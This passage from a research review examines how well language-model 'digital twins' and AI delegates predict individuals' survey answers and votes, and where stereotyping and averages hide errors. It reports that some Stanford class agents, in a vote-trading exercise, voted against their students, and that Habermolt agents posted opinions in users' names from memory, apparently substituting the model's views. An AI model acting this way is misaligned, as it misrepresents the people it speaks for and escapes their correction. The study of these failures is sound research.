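| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview | No | 69.4% |
| Boosted trees | Other survey answers and the five facts | Yes | 72.6% |
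| Claude Opus 5.5 | Interview and other survey answers | No | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | Interview and other survey answers | Yes | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | | | 79.5% |

The third column matters most for a new ballot measure. The trees learned from about 840 other participants' answers to each question and needed about 200 to match the twins built from interviews alone, while Claude Opus 5.5 needed none. Even if a city polled its residents about a housing bond, they probably wouldn't have answered the same earlier questions as the assistant's user, so the trees would have no data to learn from.

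On the 67 questions about political attitudes and voting, a twin given the five basic facts, which include party and ideology, was 62% accurate. Accuracy was 67% with the interview alone and 71% with the full record, which consists of two hours of interview and a long survey. People agreed with their own earlier answers 78% of the time, so the full record closed a little over half of the gap between the basic facts and people's own consistency.

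Many of the 150 questions offered more than two answers, which makes an exact match harder than predicting a yes or no. On the 52 questions with two answers, predictions from the full record were 84% accurate. Retest agreement was 88%, which puts the accuracy ceiling between 88% and 94%. But these questions include facts about people's lives as well as opinions. Many also have lopsided answers, judging by the 76% accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the five basic facts alone.

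The interviews seldom stated a political answer directly. Claude Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and judged that they stated the answer to 2% of the political questions and stated or implied it for 26%, compared with 70% stated or implied for questions about facts and behaviour. Some of the implied answers were guesses from the participant's ideology. For example, Claude counted the remark "I am very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations" as implying a position on the death penalty.

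When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary gave 68.7%. This suggests that an assistant could work from stored summaries, but the summaries in this study covered a complete interview on a wide range of subjects. The experiment with invented partisans also showed that ChatGPT's memory may never store a particular view.

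Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind. They designed the study and collected the data before founding it, but revised the paper afterwards.

### Twins built from 500 survey answers

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes a public dataset for building digital twins, which are models that simulate individual people. It contains 2,058 US adults' answers to 500 questions, which took each person 2.4 hours on average. Twins built from it predicted answers left out of the person's record with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again.

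This 72% measures how close the answers were, while the 69% on the GSS measures how often they matched, so the two aren't comparable. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one point out of a possible six and scores 0.83. Even random answers score well on this measure. The original test also didn't compare the twins with twins given only demographic facts.

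The record is long but not very political. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that 279 of the questions came from personality tests and 85 from tests of cognitive ability. The rest covered demographics, economic preferences, classic experiments on judgement, and prices. Apart from party and ideology, none of these categories is obviously about public policy.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave these twins a much harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The team, which included Toubia, invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether people would share a news article or accept an algorithm's role in hiring. GPT-4.1, now superseded, served as each person's twin and answered the same questions.

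| What the model knew | Accuracy (closeness) | Average correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The other 486 answers added 0.002 to the accuracy of a model that already had the 14 demographic facts, a difference that could easily be chance. They did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins distinguished people who gave high answers to a question from people who gave low ones. (The model that knew nothing about the person scored above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

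Correlations were lower still for political outcomes. Even the overall average of about 0.20 would be of little use to a delegate. If answers follow bell curves, a correlation of that size means predicting an evenly split yes/no question correctly about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% from demographics alone.

A statistical model did somewhat better, but only with data an assistant wouldn't have. Peng and colleagues trained boosted trees on other participants' answers to both the new question and the 500 earlier ones. The trees needed about 180 people's answers to match the twins' correlation, and with 650 people they hadn't reached 0.29. GPT-4.1 therefore can't be the only cause of the low scores. The 500 answers may have contained little information about the new ones, although 650 people is a small sample for learning how 500 answers relate to a new one.

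### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also found five patterns in the twins' errors. Park and colleagues later checked for the same patterns in the Claude Opus 5.5 twins.

"Insufficient individuation" means that twins are too much alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own. Some of this is reasonable, because a predictor that lacks information should stay near the average, and the boosted trees in the GSS test also varied less than people did. But a guess near the average is still wrong for a user with unusual views. The Claude twins with full records were more individual, agreeing with the person 73% of the time and with a model given no information 64% of the time.

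Stereotyping is a similar problem, in which twins answer like a typical member of the person's demographic group. In the mega-study, twins with all 500 responses answered more like twins with only demographic facts than like the real person, and their answers were about twice as far from the person's. The Claude twins agreed slightly more often with the person than with the stereotype, but they still exaggerated the role of ideology. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for real people, 0.38 for twins with full records and 0.57 for twins with only the five basic facts.

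Twins also showed "representation bias", meaning they were more accurate for some groups than others. In the mega-study, they did better for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.

Peng and colleagues count any consistent lean in the twins' views as an ideological bias. Their twins trusted other people more than the participants did, were more accepting of hiring algorithms, and were more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. A delegate with that last bias would vote for too many health levies, and its errors would all push the result in the same direction. The Claude twins had almost no overall lean towards liberal or conservative answers, but opposite errors on different issues could have cancelled out in that average.

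The last distortion is hyper-rationality. Twins drew on facts that their humans didn't know and avoided common reasoning errors. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports a test of whether an arbitrary number sways people's estimates of how many African countries there are. Qwen 2.5 Max, answering as more than 2,000 different people, gave the correct number 99.95% of the time. A twin may likewise predict the wrong vote because it correctly interprets a confusing ballot measure that its user would misread.

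### Why the studies seem to disagree

One set of twins can be 85% as consistent as real people while another has a correlation of 0.20 with them, partly because researchers use "correlation" for two different things. They can correlate one person's answers to many questions with the twin's answers to the same questions, or they can take one question and correlate many people's answers with their twins' answers.

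Suppose three people rate four proposals from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). Each cell gives the person's answer, then the twin's.

| Proposal | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner drinking water | 7, 6 | 6, 7 | 5, 6 | 0 |
| A new library | 4, 5 | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 0 |
| Higher parking fees | 4, 3 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 0 |
| A pay rise for the city council | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | 0 |
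| Correlation across questions | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 | |

The correlations across questions are high because the twins correctly predict that people like clean water more than pay rises for politicians. But they don't predict which people like a proposal more than others do, so the correlation across people is zero in every row. Measured accuracy also depends heavily on the measure chosen. Every prediction is off by exactly one point, so the closeness score is 0.83 even though no prediction matches the person's answer.

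In real data, predictions can correlate well with answers across questions but poorly across people. Park and colleagues had participants play five games with real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. For twins that knew only the five basic facts, the average correlation was 0.56 across games but 0.04 across people within a game. Zhang and Ma found the same pattern in six models tested on tasks from Toubia's dataset. Correlations across questions were medium to large, while those across people were mostly below 0.30 and, on about half of the tasks, no better than random answers.

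A delegate needs the second kind of correlation on any measure that divides voters, because knowing what is popular doesn't show how its user differs from other people.

The two kinds of correlation don't fully explain the difference in results. On the GSS, the Claude twins with full records also did well across people, with an average correlation of 0.76 on yes/no questions and 0.64 on questions with ordered answers. These figures are estimates for the attitudes underlying the answers, which tend to be higher than ordinary correlations, but the gap between them and 0.20 is too large for that to be the main reason.

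I think the bigger reason is how closely the new question resembles what is already in the record. The GSS asks about abortion in seven different circumstances. A twin built from survey answers predicted the answers to at most four questions at a time, so its input always included at least three of the person's other answers on abortion. The mega-study's twins often had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from personality tests.

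A few answers on the same subject seem to account for much of the advantage that survey answers have over demographic facts. In the first version of the GSS study, Park and colleagues built twins of 100 people from survey answers and game results but withheld everything in the same category as the question. This removed only 4% of the record on average, yet the twins' accuracy was 76% of retest agreement, not far above the 71% for demographic facts. In the revised version, which withheld only the questions themselves, the survey twins reached about 87%, compared with 76% for demographic facts. The two versions used different models, so the comparison isn't clean.

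Zhang and Ma similarly found that twins given only the parts of a record most relevant to personality predicted answers to a personality test nearly as well as twins given the whole record. An assistant may therefore learn more about its user's position on a rent measure from three conversations about housing than from hundreds about other things.

Answers to familiar questions may also be easier to predict because the questions are discussed in the models' training data. The mega-study's twins strongly preferred default options in a classic published experiment but not in a newly designed one. The GSS and many of the tasks in Toubia's dataset are well known, while a new ballot measure won't be in a model's training data.

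The studies also differ in what they count as demographics. The mega-study's 14 demographic facts included party, ideology, religion and how often the person attended services, all of which can reveal a lot about someone's politics. Its result therefore means that the other answers added almost no accuracy once the model had these 14 facts, not that age, sex and income predict people as well as 500 answers do. This definition can't be the main reason the studies disagree, though, because the revised GSS study also counted party and ideology as basic facts, and the full record still added 12 points.

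### Newer models and fine-tuning

Newer models haven't consistently produced better twins. Peng and colleagues repeated their tests with GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro. Their best overall result still came from GPT-4.1, with its randomness setting at zero, and the correlation rose only to 0.232. Zhang and Ma tested six models, whose accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. The two best were older versions of DeepSeek V3, ahead of the newer DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B-it. None of the six was among the strongest models of late 2026, so a leading model might do better.

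On the GSS, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 raised accuracy by about four percentage points, but the gain was almost the same for twins with full records as for those with only the five basic facts. The newer model was better at predicting how people answer surveys in general, but not noticeably better at using information about the individual.

Fine-tuning helped when the training data included other people's answers to the same questions. It raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on the GSS from 69.0% to 75.2%, the best result in the study. In the mega-study, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the original 500 questions did not outperform the ordinary model overall on the new questions.

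### Completing a political questionnaire

The tests so far used records that were only partly political, but *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) used entirely political ones. Before Switzerland's 2023 election, candidates for parliament filled in a questionnaire for Smartvote, a voting-advice website. For each of the 192 who won seats, the researchers gave a language model the politician's yes/no answers to 60 policy questions and had it predict their responses to seven statements about values.

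Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that is now superseded, was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 61.6% for always giving the majority answer. Smaller and older models were less accurate with the same record. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 scored 83.9%, GPT-3.5 65.8%, and the 8B version of Llama 64.1%.

The largest model was right at least 93% of the time on the free market, redistribution, crime and the environment, but only 67% of the time on whether innocent people have anything to fear from state security measures. It scored 88.3% on whether digitalisation brings more opportunities than risks, but always guessing the majority answer would have scored slightly higher, because nearly all the politicians agreed with the statement. The 88.8% average therefore includes a question on which a politician's 60 answers did not help the model do better than that guess.

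These results probably overstate how well the method would work for ordinary voters. Politicians' views are much more consistent than voters' views, as the estimates for US state legislators showed, and Swiss politicians usually belong to a party with a published programme. The study had no baseline that predicted answers from party alone, so it is unclear how much the 60 answers revealed beyond party. In Kim and Lee's test, GPT-4o was right about 70% of the time for ordinary Americans, but the two tests used different questions and different amounts of data, so the difference between politicians and voters probably explains only part of the gap.

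The Swiss test also predicted general values from specific policy positions, which may be easier than the reverse. Someone who supports higher taxes on the rich, more generous benefits and a minimum wage will very probably agree that the state should redistribute wealth. An assistant predicting someone's position on a ballot measure often has to start from general values, and people can reject a proposal that fits their values, as in the housing bond example.

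## How closely have AI delegates matched the people they represent?

Several teams have built AI delegates, but very few have compared a delegate's votes with those of the person it represents. The most direct comparison so far comes from a class of thirty students.

### Ten votes in a Stanford class

In 2026 the political economist Andrew Hall taught an undergraduate class on AI and governance at Stanford's business school with Madeleine Mayhew and Piper Fleming. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes how they first had the students vote yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, which are motions put to a company's investors. The students didn't know that these votes would later serve as a test.

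In class, each student trained an agent by talking to it about how it should vote. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, now superseded model. A program saved each student's answers in a file and put the whole file in the agent's prompt, without any fine-tuning. On the ten proposals, the agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, and two agents matched all ten.

One of those two belonged to a student who started with a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the agent kept asking about subjects the paragraph had already covered. She told it to ask ten questions she would find really hard, and it moved on to gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions but told the agent to argue with his answers. From time to time it summarised what it had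 learned, and he responded to the summaries.

Other students tried different approaches. One answered only five questions, but gave each answer as a set of rules with exceptions. Another let the agent choose all the questions and then asked what it had assumed about him. It had correctly inferred that he favoured transparency over restrictions, a principle he had never stated. A third student had Claude write a statement of her values based on the newsletters she followed. This was the closest anyone came to inferring positions from past behaviour, but *Training AI to Govern for Us* gives no score for any of these three agents.

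Hall's team thinks hard questions and debate are probably a good way to train agents. Two agents' perfect scores are weak evidence for this, since the team picked those agents out after seeing the results. The team puts the odds of two perfect scores at about 1 in 4,600 if the agents were guessing at random, which fits a test of about 22 agents. But the agents did better than chance on average, and if each of 22 agents had a 62% chance of getting any vote right, the odds of at least two perfect scores would be about 1 in 70.

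Some agents were therefore probably better than others, but not necessarily because of their interviews. Claude Haiku 4.5 may have had its own tendencies on shareholder proposals, and its votes would then match those of any student who shared them. The team could have checked this by having the model vote without any student's file.

The experiment also didn't compare the agents with a baseline that always predicts the majority's vote, which would have beaten them if the students split 65 to 35 on a typical proposal. With 22 agents casting ten votes each, the 95% confidence interval around the 62% runs from roughly 56% to 68%, and it would be wider if it accounted for all the agents voting on the same ten proposals. The students voted only once, so we don't know how consistent their own answers were.

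These agents had also asked their users about their views before voting, so the result doesn't show how well an agent would do by inference alone. It also suggests that even a direct interview may not be enough for a small model.

### Delegates for shareholders

Shareholder voting is a convenient place to test AI delegates because investors vote on thousands of public proposals. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI delegates for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers usually vote for these investors. Some funds let investors choose from a few ready-made voting policies instead, but only 2% of eligible investors joined when the fund company Vanguard piloted this.

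Under the proposal, each investor would have an AI representative trained on their stated preferences. The fund would add up the representatives' predicted votes, weighted by how much each investor owns. Each representative would explain its votes so the investor could correct it. Fulay and colleagues suggest testing the representatives against investors' real votes on existing proposals, much as the Stanford class did on a small scale, but they report no results of their own.

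They also hope that representatives will eventually predict how investors would vote if they had more time and knowledge. Researchers can't grade such a system against investors' ordinary votes. If it votes no where a busy investor voted yes, it may be wrong about the investor, or it may have correctly predicted what they would conclude after reading the proposal. To tell which, researchers would need some investors to study the proposal before voting.

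*I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* describes a personal delegate that Hall built for shareholder votes. It ran on Claude Opus 4.5, also since superseded, and worked from a summary of Hall's views on corporate governance, such as a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. Hall tested it on a divisive proposal that asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks from its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons Hall would have given. This was a single vote, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of matching it. Hall also found that wording in a proposal could change the delegate's vote.

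A second system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, imitated ISS, a company that advises funds on how to vote. Hall wrote ISS's principles into the prompt, and the system agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals, although small changes to the instructions noticeably changed the rate of agreement. A delegate might not do as well for an ordinary investor, who has no written voting policy to copy. Commercial tools avoid this problem because they apply policies and rules set by the institutions that use them (*AI and the Future of Proxy Research*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance).

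### Speaking from memory

Habermolt, a public website where AI agents debate on behalf of their users, is closer to what Schneier and Sanders have in mind. As Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*, each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. On a schedule set by the user, it looks through the open debates and joins those it judges it has sufficient notes for. It then writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks possible consensus statements, all without consulting the user. Users can also send their agent to a particular debate, and the agent then interviews them about the topic first.

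By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 debates. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each debate were to one another, but did not test whether they matched the users' own. They used cosine similarity, which compares texts represented as lists of numbers and gives a score of 1 when the numbers in both lists are in the same proportions.

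| How the opinion was produced | Number of opinions | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, by an agent hosted on Habermolt | 766 | 0.745 |
| By an agent hosted elsewhere | 107 | 0.747 |
| After an interview on the topic | 33 | 0.649 |

Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those they wrote after an interview. In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions in a debate opened with the same phrase. All but one of the agents in that debate had a "substantial" profile of their user, but the threshold for that label was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

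Opinions based on longer profiles were, if anything, slightly more similar to other opinions. The correlation between profile length and similarity was +0.15. Low and colleagues suspect that the model's own views were replacing the users'.

Similar opinions are only indirect evidence of this, because Habermolt's users may really agree with one another. Similarity scores can also miss disagreement, since an opinion in favour of banning social media for under-15s may use nearly the same words as one against it. Diverse opinions wouldn't show that an agent represents its users accurately either, because an agent that invented a different position for every user would also produce them.

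Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't fully explain the gap between 0.745 and 0.649. But they didn't compare the same people's opinions with and without an interview, and users who chose to be interviewed may have had more unusual views. In a better test, the agent would write down its user's position from memory, then ask the user for their position before revealing what it wrote.

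An interview can also influence the opinion it is meant to discover. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a parent who leans towards a social media ban when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Some of the extra variety after interviews may therefore have come from the questions.

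Habermolt relies on its users to catch mistakes. Each week, a language model compares the agent's recent actions with its notes on the user, and the site emails the user about the action most likely to misrepresent them. The user can edit the opinion, have the agent rewrite it or withdraw it. Yet of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one.

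The other 83 may have been happy with their agents, or they may not have looked. Low and Duys point out that people have little reason to check when a debate won't change anything. The emails can also miss errors in the notes, because an opinion based on a false note will agree with that note. Correcting the notes changes only future opinions, so the user has to find and fix any similar mistakes in earlier debates.

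### Satisfied users

In a much larger study from Google DeepMind, 746 US adults helped decide how to divide budgets for AI policy and said how they felt about being represented (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). The privacy budget, for example, covered four priorities, including limits on government surveillance and payment for personal data.

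Each participant tried three ways of taking part, in random order and on different topics. In one, they spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, they gave their views to a single AI, which wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single AI.

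Anthis and colleagues conclude that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap and 82% of the perceived fairness gap between the single AI and direct participation. The 68% comes from a questionnaire people completed after each process. On the ten-point scale, the agents closed only about 53% of the gap, calculated as (6.9 − 6.1)/(7.6 − 6.1).

None of these figures measures accuracy. Participants generally agreed that their agents had represented their opinions accurately, but the agents, which ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash, had little to infer. Participants had already said how they would divide the budget, and the agent had that answer when it interviewed them. Participants' views of their agent's accuracy also explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and having an agent do it.

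Participants' preferred budgets also changed by an average of 13.9 percentage points after an agent represented them. Some of this may have been because survey answers ordinarily vary, but an agent could have argued faithfully for a budget that its user no longer wanted by the end of the experiment.

People can feel well represented by an agent that often disagrees with them. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 UK residents help design agents to represent them on household energy. After correcting the agents' descriptions of them and trying the agents out, most came to think their agents represented them well. The participants and their agents then responded separately to the same five scenarios. Agreement was mixed, and the agents' answers were more alike and more decisive than the people's. Fell argues that helping to build an agent can make people trust it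 too much. The study is too small to show how often this happens, but a person's approval of an agent's description of them clearly doesn't confirm that they would agree with its next decision.

People may also be poor at choosing between agents. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), each participant could delegate to an agent based on their stated preferences or one based on their choices. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the agent that matched them better, which was not significantly different from chance. The agent based on choices was at least as accurate as the other for about three-quarters of participants. This is some support for learning from behaviour, although real political records are seldom as clear as experimental choices.

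### Would the group decide the same thing?

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a delegate by whether the group reaches an equivalent outcome when the delegate takes its user's place. The paper argues that requiring identical words is too strict, because much of what people say makes no difference to the result. Comparing words one message at a time can also be too lenient, because small differences may add up over a discussion.

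Their measure compares the outcome when people represent themselves, *ω*, with the outcome when agents replace some or all of them, *ω*′:

gap = max *L*(E[*Q*(*ω*)], E[*Q*(*ω*′)])

*Q* gives the value of an outcome to each participant, E averages over possible outcomes, and *L* measures how far apart the two sets of values are. The maximum is the largest gap across a range of decision procedures and ways of valuing outcomes, and a good delegate keeps it small.

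Taking the maximum makes the test much harder to pass. If a measure passes by 700 votes to 300, almost any delegate would produce the right outcome, because one wrong vote wouldn't change it. But a delegate that voted wrongly would fail if the range included a procedure in which its vote was decisive.

Jarrett and colleagues tried a simpler version of the test with records of 2,290 people in the UK discussing divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each person had written an opinion, and an AI mediator had drafted a statement that the group might agree on. Everyone then criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Chinchilla, an old DeepMind model, to write the criticisms in the participants' place.

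The models were tested on 462 people whose discussions had been kept out of the training data. When criticism from the fine-tuned models replaced one person's or the whole group's, the value of the final statement to the people replaced fell little or not at all. Versions without fine-tuning produced clearly worse statements.

This is an encouraging result for a narrow task. The models already had each person's written opinion on the same question, so they didn't have to infer a position. Another model estimated how much people would agree with the new statements, and no human participants rated them. The test also used only one mediator, which tended to ignore unusual criticisms, so a bad substitute for one person might have had little effect on the new statements.

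One participant supported a wealth tax but warned, for the second time, that rich people would leave if it was too severe. The smaller fine-tuned model just agreed with the draft. The larger one repeated the warning, which was probably in the opinion it had been given.

Agents with less information have done badly at reproducing a real group's decision. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) describes a simulation of a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, in which citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The agents knew each real participant's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Of the real participants who initially took a side, 57% wanted to resume construction. The equivalent figure for different sets of agents ranged from 29% to 89%, and discussion among the agents didn't reliably bring them closer to the panel. The result is a reason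 to be wary of relying on demographics and party, but it doesn't show how a well-informed delegate would perform, because these agents had no record of their person's opinions on energy.

Both what an agent knows and how it argues can affect the outcome. Before their experiment with people, Anthis and colleagues ran thousands of budget discussions between agents representing invented people. Agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. In one set of 6,000 discussions, the final budget was 75% similar to the one the represented person wanted. But budgets from groups without that person's agent were 69% similar, so the agent's presence accounted for only about six percentage points.

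A week after the voting test, Hall's team gave each Stanford agent 100 tokens and let the agents trade votes with one another on the three proposals that had divided the students most. The students could watch but couldn't intervene. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, which pleased the student. Another changed its vote on the proposal its student cared about most, with no clear justification, and a third voted against its student on all three proposals.

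A list of yes and no answers doesn't show which votes a person would be willing to trade.

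## Which people and which issues does inference get wrong?

An assistant's average accuracy can hide large differences between issues as well as between people.

### Issues that follow party lines

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares topics most directly, using a telephone survey taken after Taiwan's January 2024 election. Three language models predicted each person's answers to 14 questions from their answers to 28 others and a few background facts, including party. Qwen3.5 27B got 52% right, gpt-oss 120B 51% and Gemma3 27B 48%, compared with 47% for always giving the most common answer. A random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, got 58% after training on about 960 other people's answers to the same questions.

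| What the models predicted | Possible answers | Language models, average | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party would best improve welfare | 5 | 67% | 66% |
| How well the government handled COVID-19 | 4 | 63% | 66% |
| Whether a strong leader who ignores parliament would be good | 5 | 47% | 51% |
| Next year's economy | 5 | 44% | 52% |
| How much the person likes the governing party | 11 | 30% | 41% |
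| Independence or unification with China | 11 | 23% | 56% |

Ku and colleagues conclude that attitudes closely tied to party are the easiest to predict, and that moral and personal judgements, such as views on strong leaders and the economy, are harder. The table only partly supports this. Liking the governing party is very closely tied to party, but it ranks near the bottom because the models had to pick the exact number on a scale from 0 to 10. Comparing questions with five possible answers is fairer, and among those, accuracy is at least 20 points higher on the party question than on the other two. But the published baseline is an average over all 14 questions, so the gap could also mean that people agreed more about welfare.

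The question about independence is the only one about a policy position. It produced the largest gap between the language models and the random forest, even though the prompt included how common each answer was in the population. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes models cautious about such a sensitive subject, but removing that training improved Gemma3's score on the question and worsened gpt-oss's.

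Schneier and Sanders, who proposed the AI proxy, have also tested how accurately a model can estimate the views of different groups (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*). With Gong, they asked GPT-4o-mini, now superseded, to estimate how 20 groups of Americans, defined by race, gender and ideology, had answered 84 policy questions. The estimates were less accurate for conservative groups than for moderates. They seemed to be more accurate than average on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender, although the researchers inferred this indirectly from numerical representations of the questions' wording.

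These are estimates for groups, so they don't show whether the model could predict any one person's answer.

Both studies fit the explanation that party predicts a person's view only on issues where most Democrats are on one side and most Republicans are on the other. Abortion is such an issue in the United States, but local measures usually aren't, which is why party predicts votes on them so poorly. Technical questions, such as how a city should refinance its debt, rarely come up in national politics, so most voters have never heard their party's position on them. The parties may not have taken sides yet on a new question. If they do so during the campaign, a prediction made at the start would miss the change.

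Party explains only part of why some issues are easier to predict than others. Kim and Lee found that how closely a question in the General Social Survey (GSS) was related to ideology accounted for only about 5% of the differences in predictability. Their method learned from other people's answers, which can reveal patterns unrelated to ideology, and many of the questions weren't political. Positions on an issue that doesn't divide people by ideology can also be easy to predict if nearly everyone agrees. *A Political Spectrograph* (2025) found that Americans' positions on corporate regulation and global trade changed relatively little from left to right, apparently because of broad agreement.

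Inferring a person's position on one issue from their position on another may work much worse outside the United States. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman, 2026) combined surveys of 2.13 million people in 155 countries. The correlation between people's economic and social positions was 0.54 in the United States, the highest of the 96 countries where it could be measured. The median was 0.01.

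If positions follow bell curves, the American correlation of 0.54 between economic and social views would let an assistant use someone's economic views to guess which side of the national median they are on for social issues, and be right about 68% of the time. For people with median economic views, the guess would be no better than chance. In Hungary the correlation was −0.16, so an assistant that assumed the American pattern would be right only about 45% of the time. Measurement error may make these correlations look weaker than they are, but correcting for it probably wouldn't make Hungary resemble the United States.

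### People who don't fit the stereotype

An assistant that knows little else about someone may do best to guess that they resemble their group, but language models exaggerate what the group is like. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that models tended to place Republicans further right, and Democrats further left, than each group's average answers in a national survey.

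Bang and colleagues measured how much individual differences shrink when models simulate survey respondents. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as in real people's. The most extreme model, GPT-6.1-Sol, more than doubled the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and the spread of its answers within each party was only 41% of the real spread.

Telling a model that real people hold mixed views didn't solve the problem, and this and similar remedies mostly made the answers more random. The correlation between Qwen3.8-27B's first and second answers to the same question fell to between 33% and 59% of the correlation for real people asked ten days apart. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person a few lasting disagreements with their party, chosen at random. That makes a simulated population more realistic, but an assistant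 has to know where its own user disagrees with their party.

People with weak party ties are harder to predict. Kim and Lee found independents less predictable than strong partisans in all their tests. This is apparently not because their answers are more random, since weaker partisans in Bang and colleagues' data repeated their answers about as reliably as stronger ones. Many independents may therefore have stable views that the models miss.

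A stereotype can even be wrong about most of a group. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models six facts, including party, about each of 340 Americans and asked whether the person would agree that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, but only 4% did. On the five-point scale, its average error was 1.62 points for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. The model seems to have treated the vaccine-sceptical Republicans in news coverage as typical.

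Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini were also less accurate for Republicans, though by smaller margins. None of the three models predicted the neutral answer for more than 5% of people, although 26% gave it. An assistant that did the same would assign a side to many neutral users.

Kim and Lee's method was less accurate for racial minorities than for White respondents, and for people with less education or lower incomes. The differences by education and income were small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.028 higher for people with graduate degrees than for those who hadn't finished high school. The mega-study of digital twins and the Brazilian experiment also found lower accuracy for less educated people. But voter-file vendors find Black Americans' party especially easy to identify, so a group's party can be easy to infer even when its members' views on particular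 issues are hard to predict.

Models may also struggle when told that someone's views are mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and other older models to speak as people described to them. The models did an average of 9.7% worse when the description combined traits or opinions that rarely go together, and they had the most trouble with political descriptions.

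*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared Gemini's voting advice in Germany with recommendations based on experts' ratings of the parties. For 32% of voters, another party would have matched their views on three issues better than the one Gemini recommended. The two methods agreed most closely for supporters of the far-right AfD. Gemini was far more likely to suggest a different party to supporters of Die Linke or of BSW, which combines left-wing economic policies with opposition to immigration. BSW was only founded in 2024, so Gemini may have had less information about it.

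### How an average hides dissenters

Suppose 80% of each party's supporters follow the party line on a measure. A rule that always predicts the party line is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about every dissenter. A more sophisticated assistant might get 95% of the loyal supporters right and 30% of the dissenters. Its overall accuracy would be

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.82

Even with an overall score of 82%, inference would be wrong more than half the time for people who break with their party. If each person had an independent 20% chance of doing so on each of ten such measures, about 89% would break with their party at least once.

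Researchers don't seem to have published a direct test of how well language models predict the views of people who dissent from their party. Gains in average accuracy don't show whether predictions about dissenters improved. Huang and Lee, for example, found that moving party to the top of each profile made two of the three models more accurate at predicting people's confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. If the models gave party more weight as a result, they may have become less accurate about dissenters.

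The closest design is in Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They told 13 models a user's political identity, opinion on an issue, or both, and some of the opinions clashed with the identity. Some models responded more to the identity label and others to the stated opinion. But the study measured how far the models' own commentary moved left or right, not whether they could predict the user's opinions on other issues.

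To test this directly, researchers should find people who broke with their party on earlier questions, then compare the assistant's accuracy on later questions for them and for loyal supporters. If researchers select people for an unexpected answer and then score predictions of that same answer, even the best possible predictor will look bad. The long records behind the GSS digital twins could probably support the recommended test now.

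### What you would say, or what is good for you

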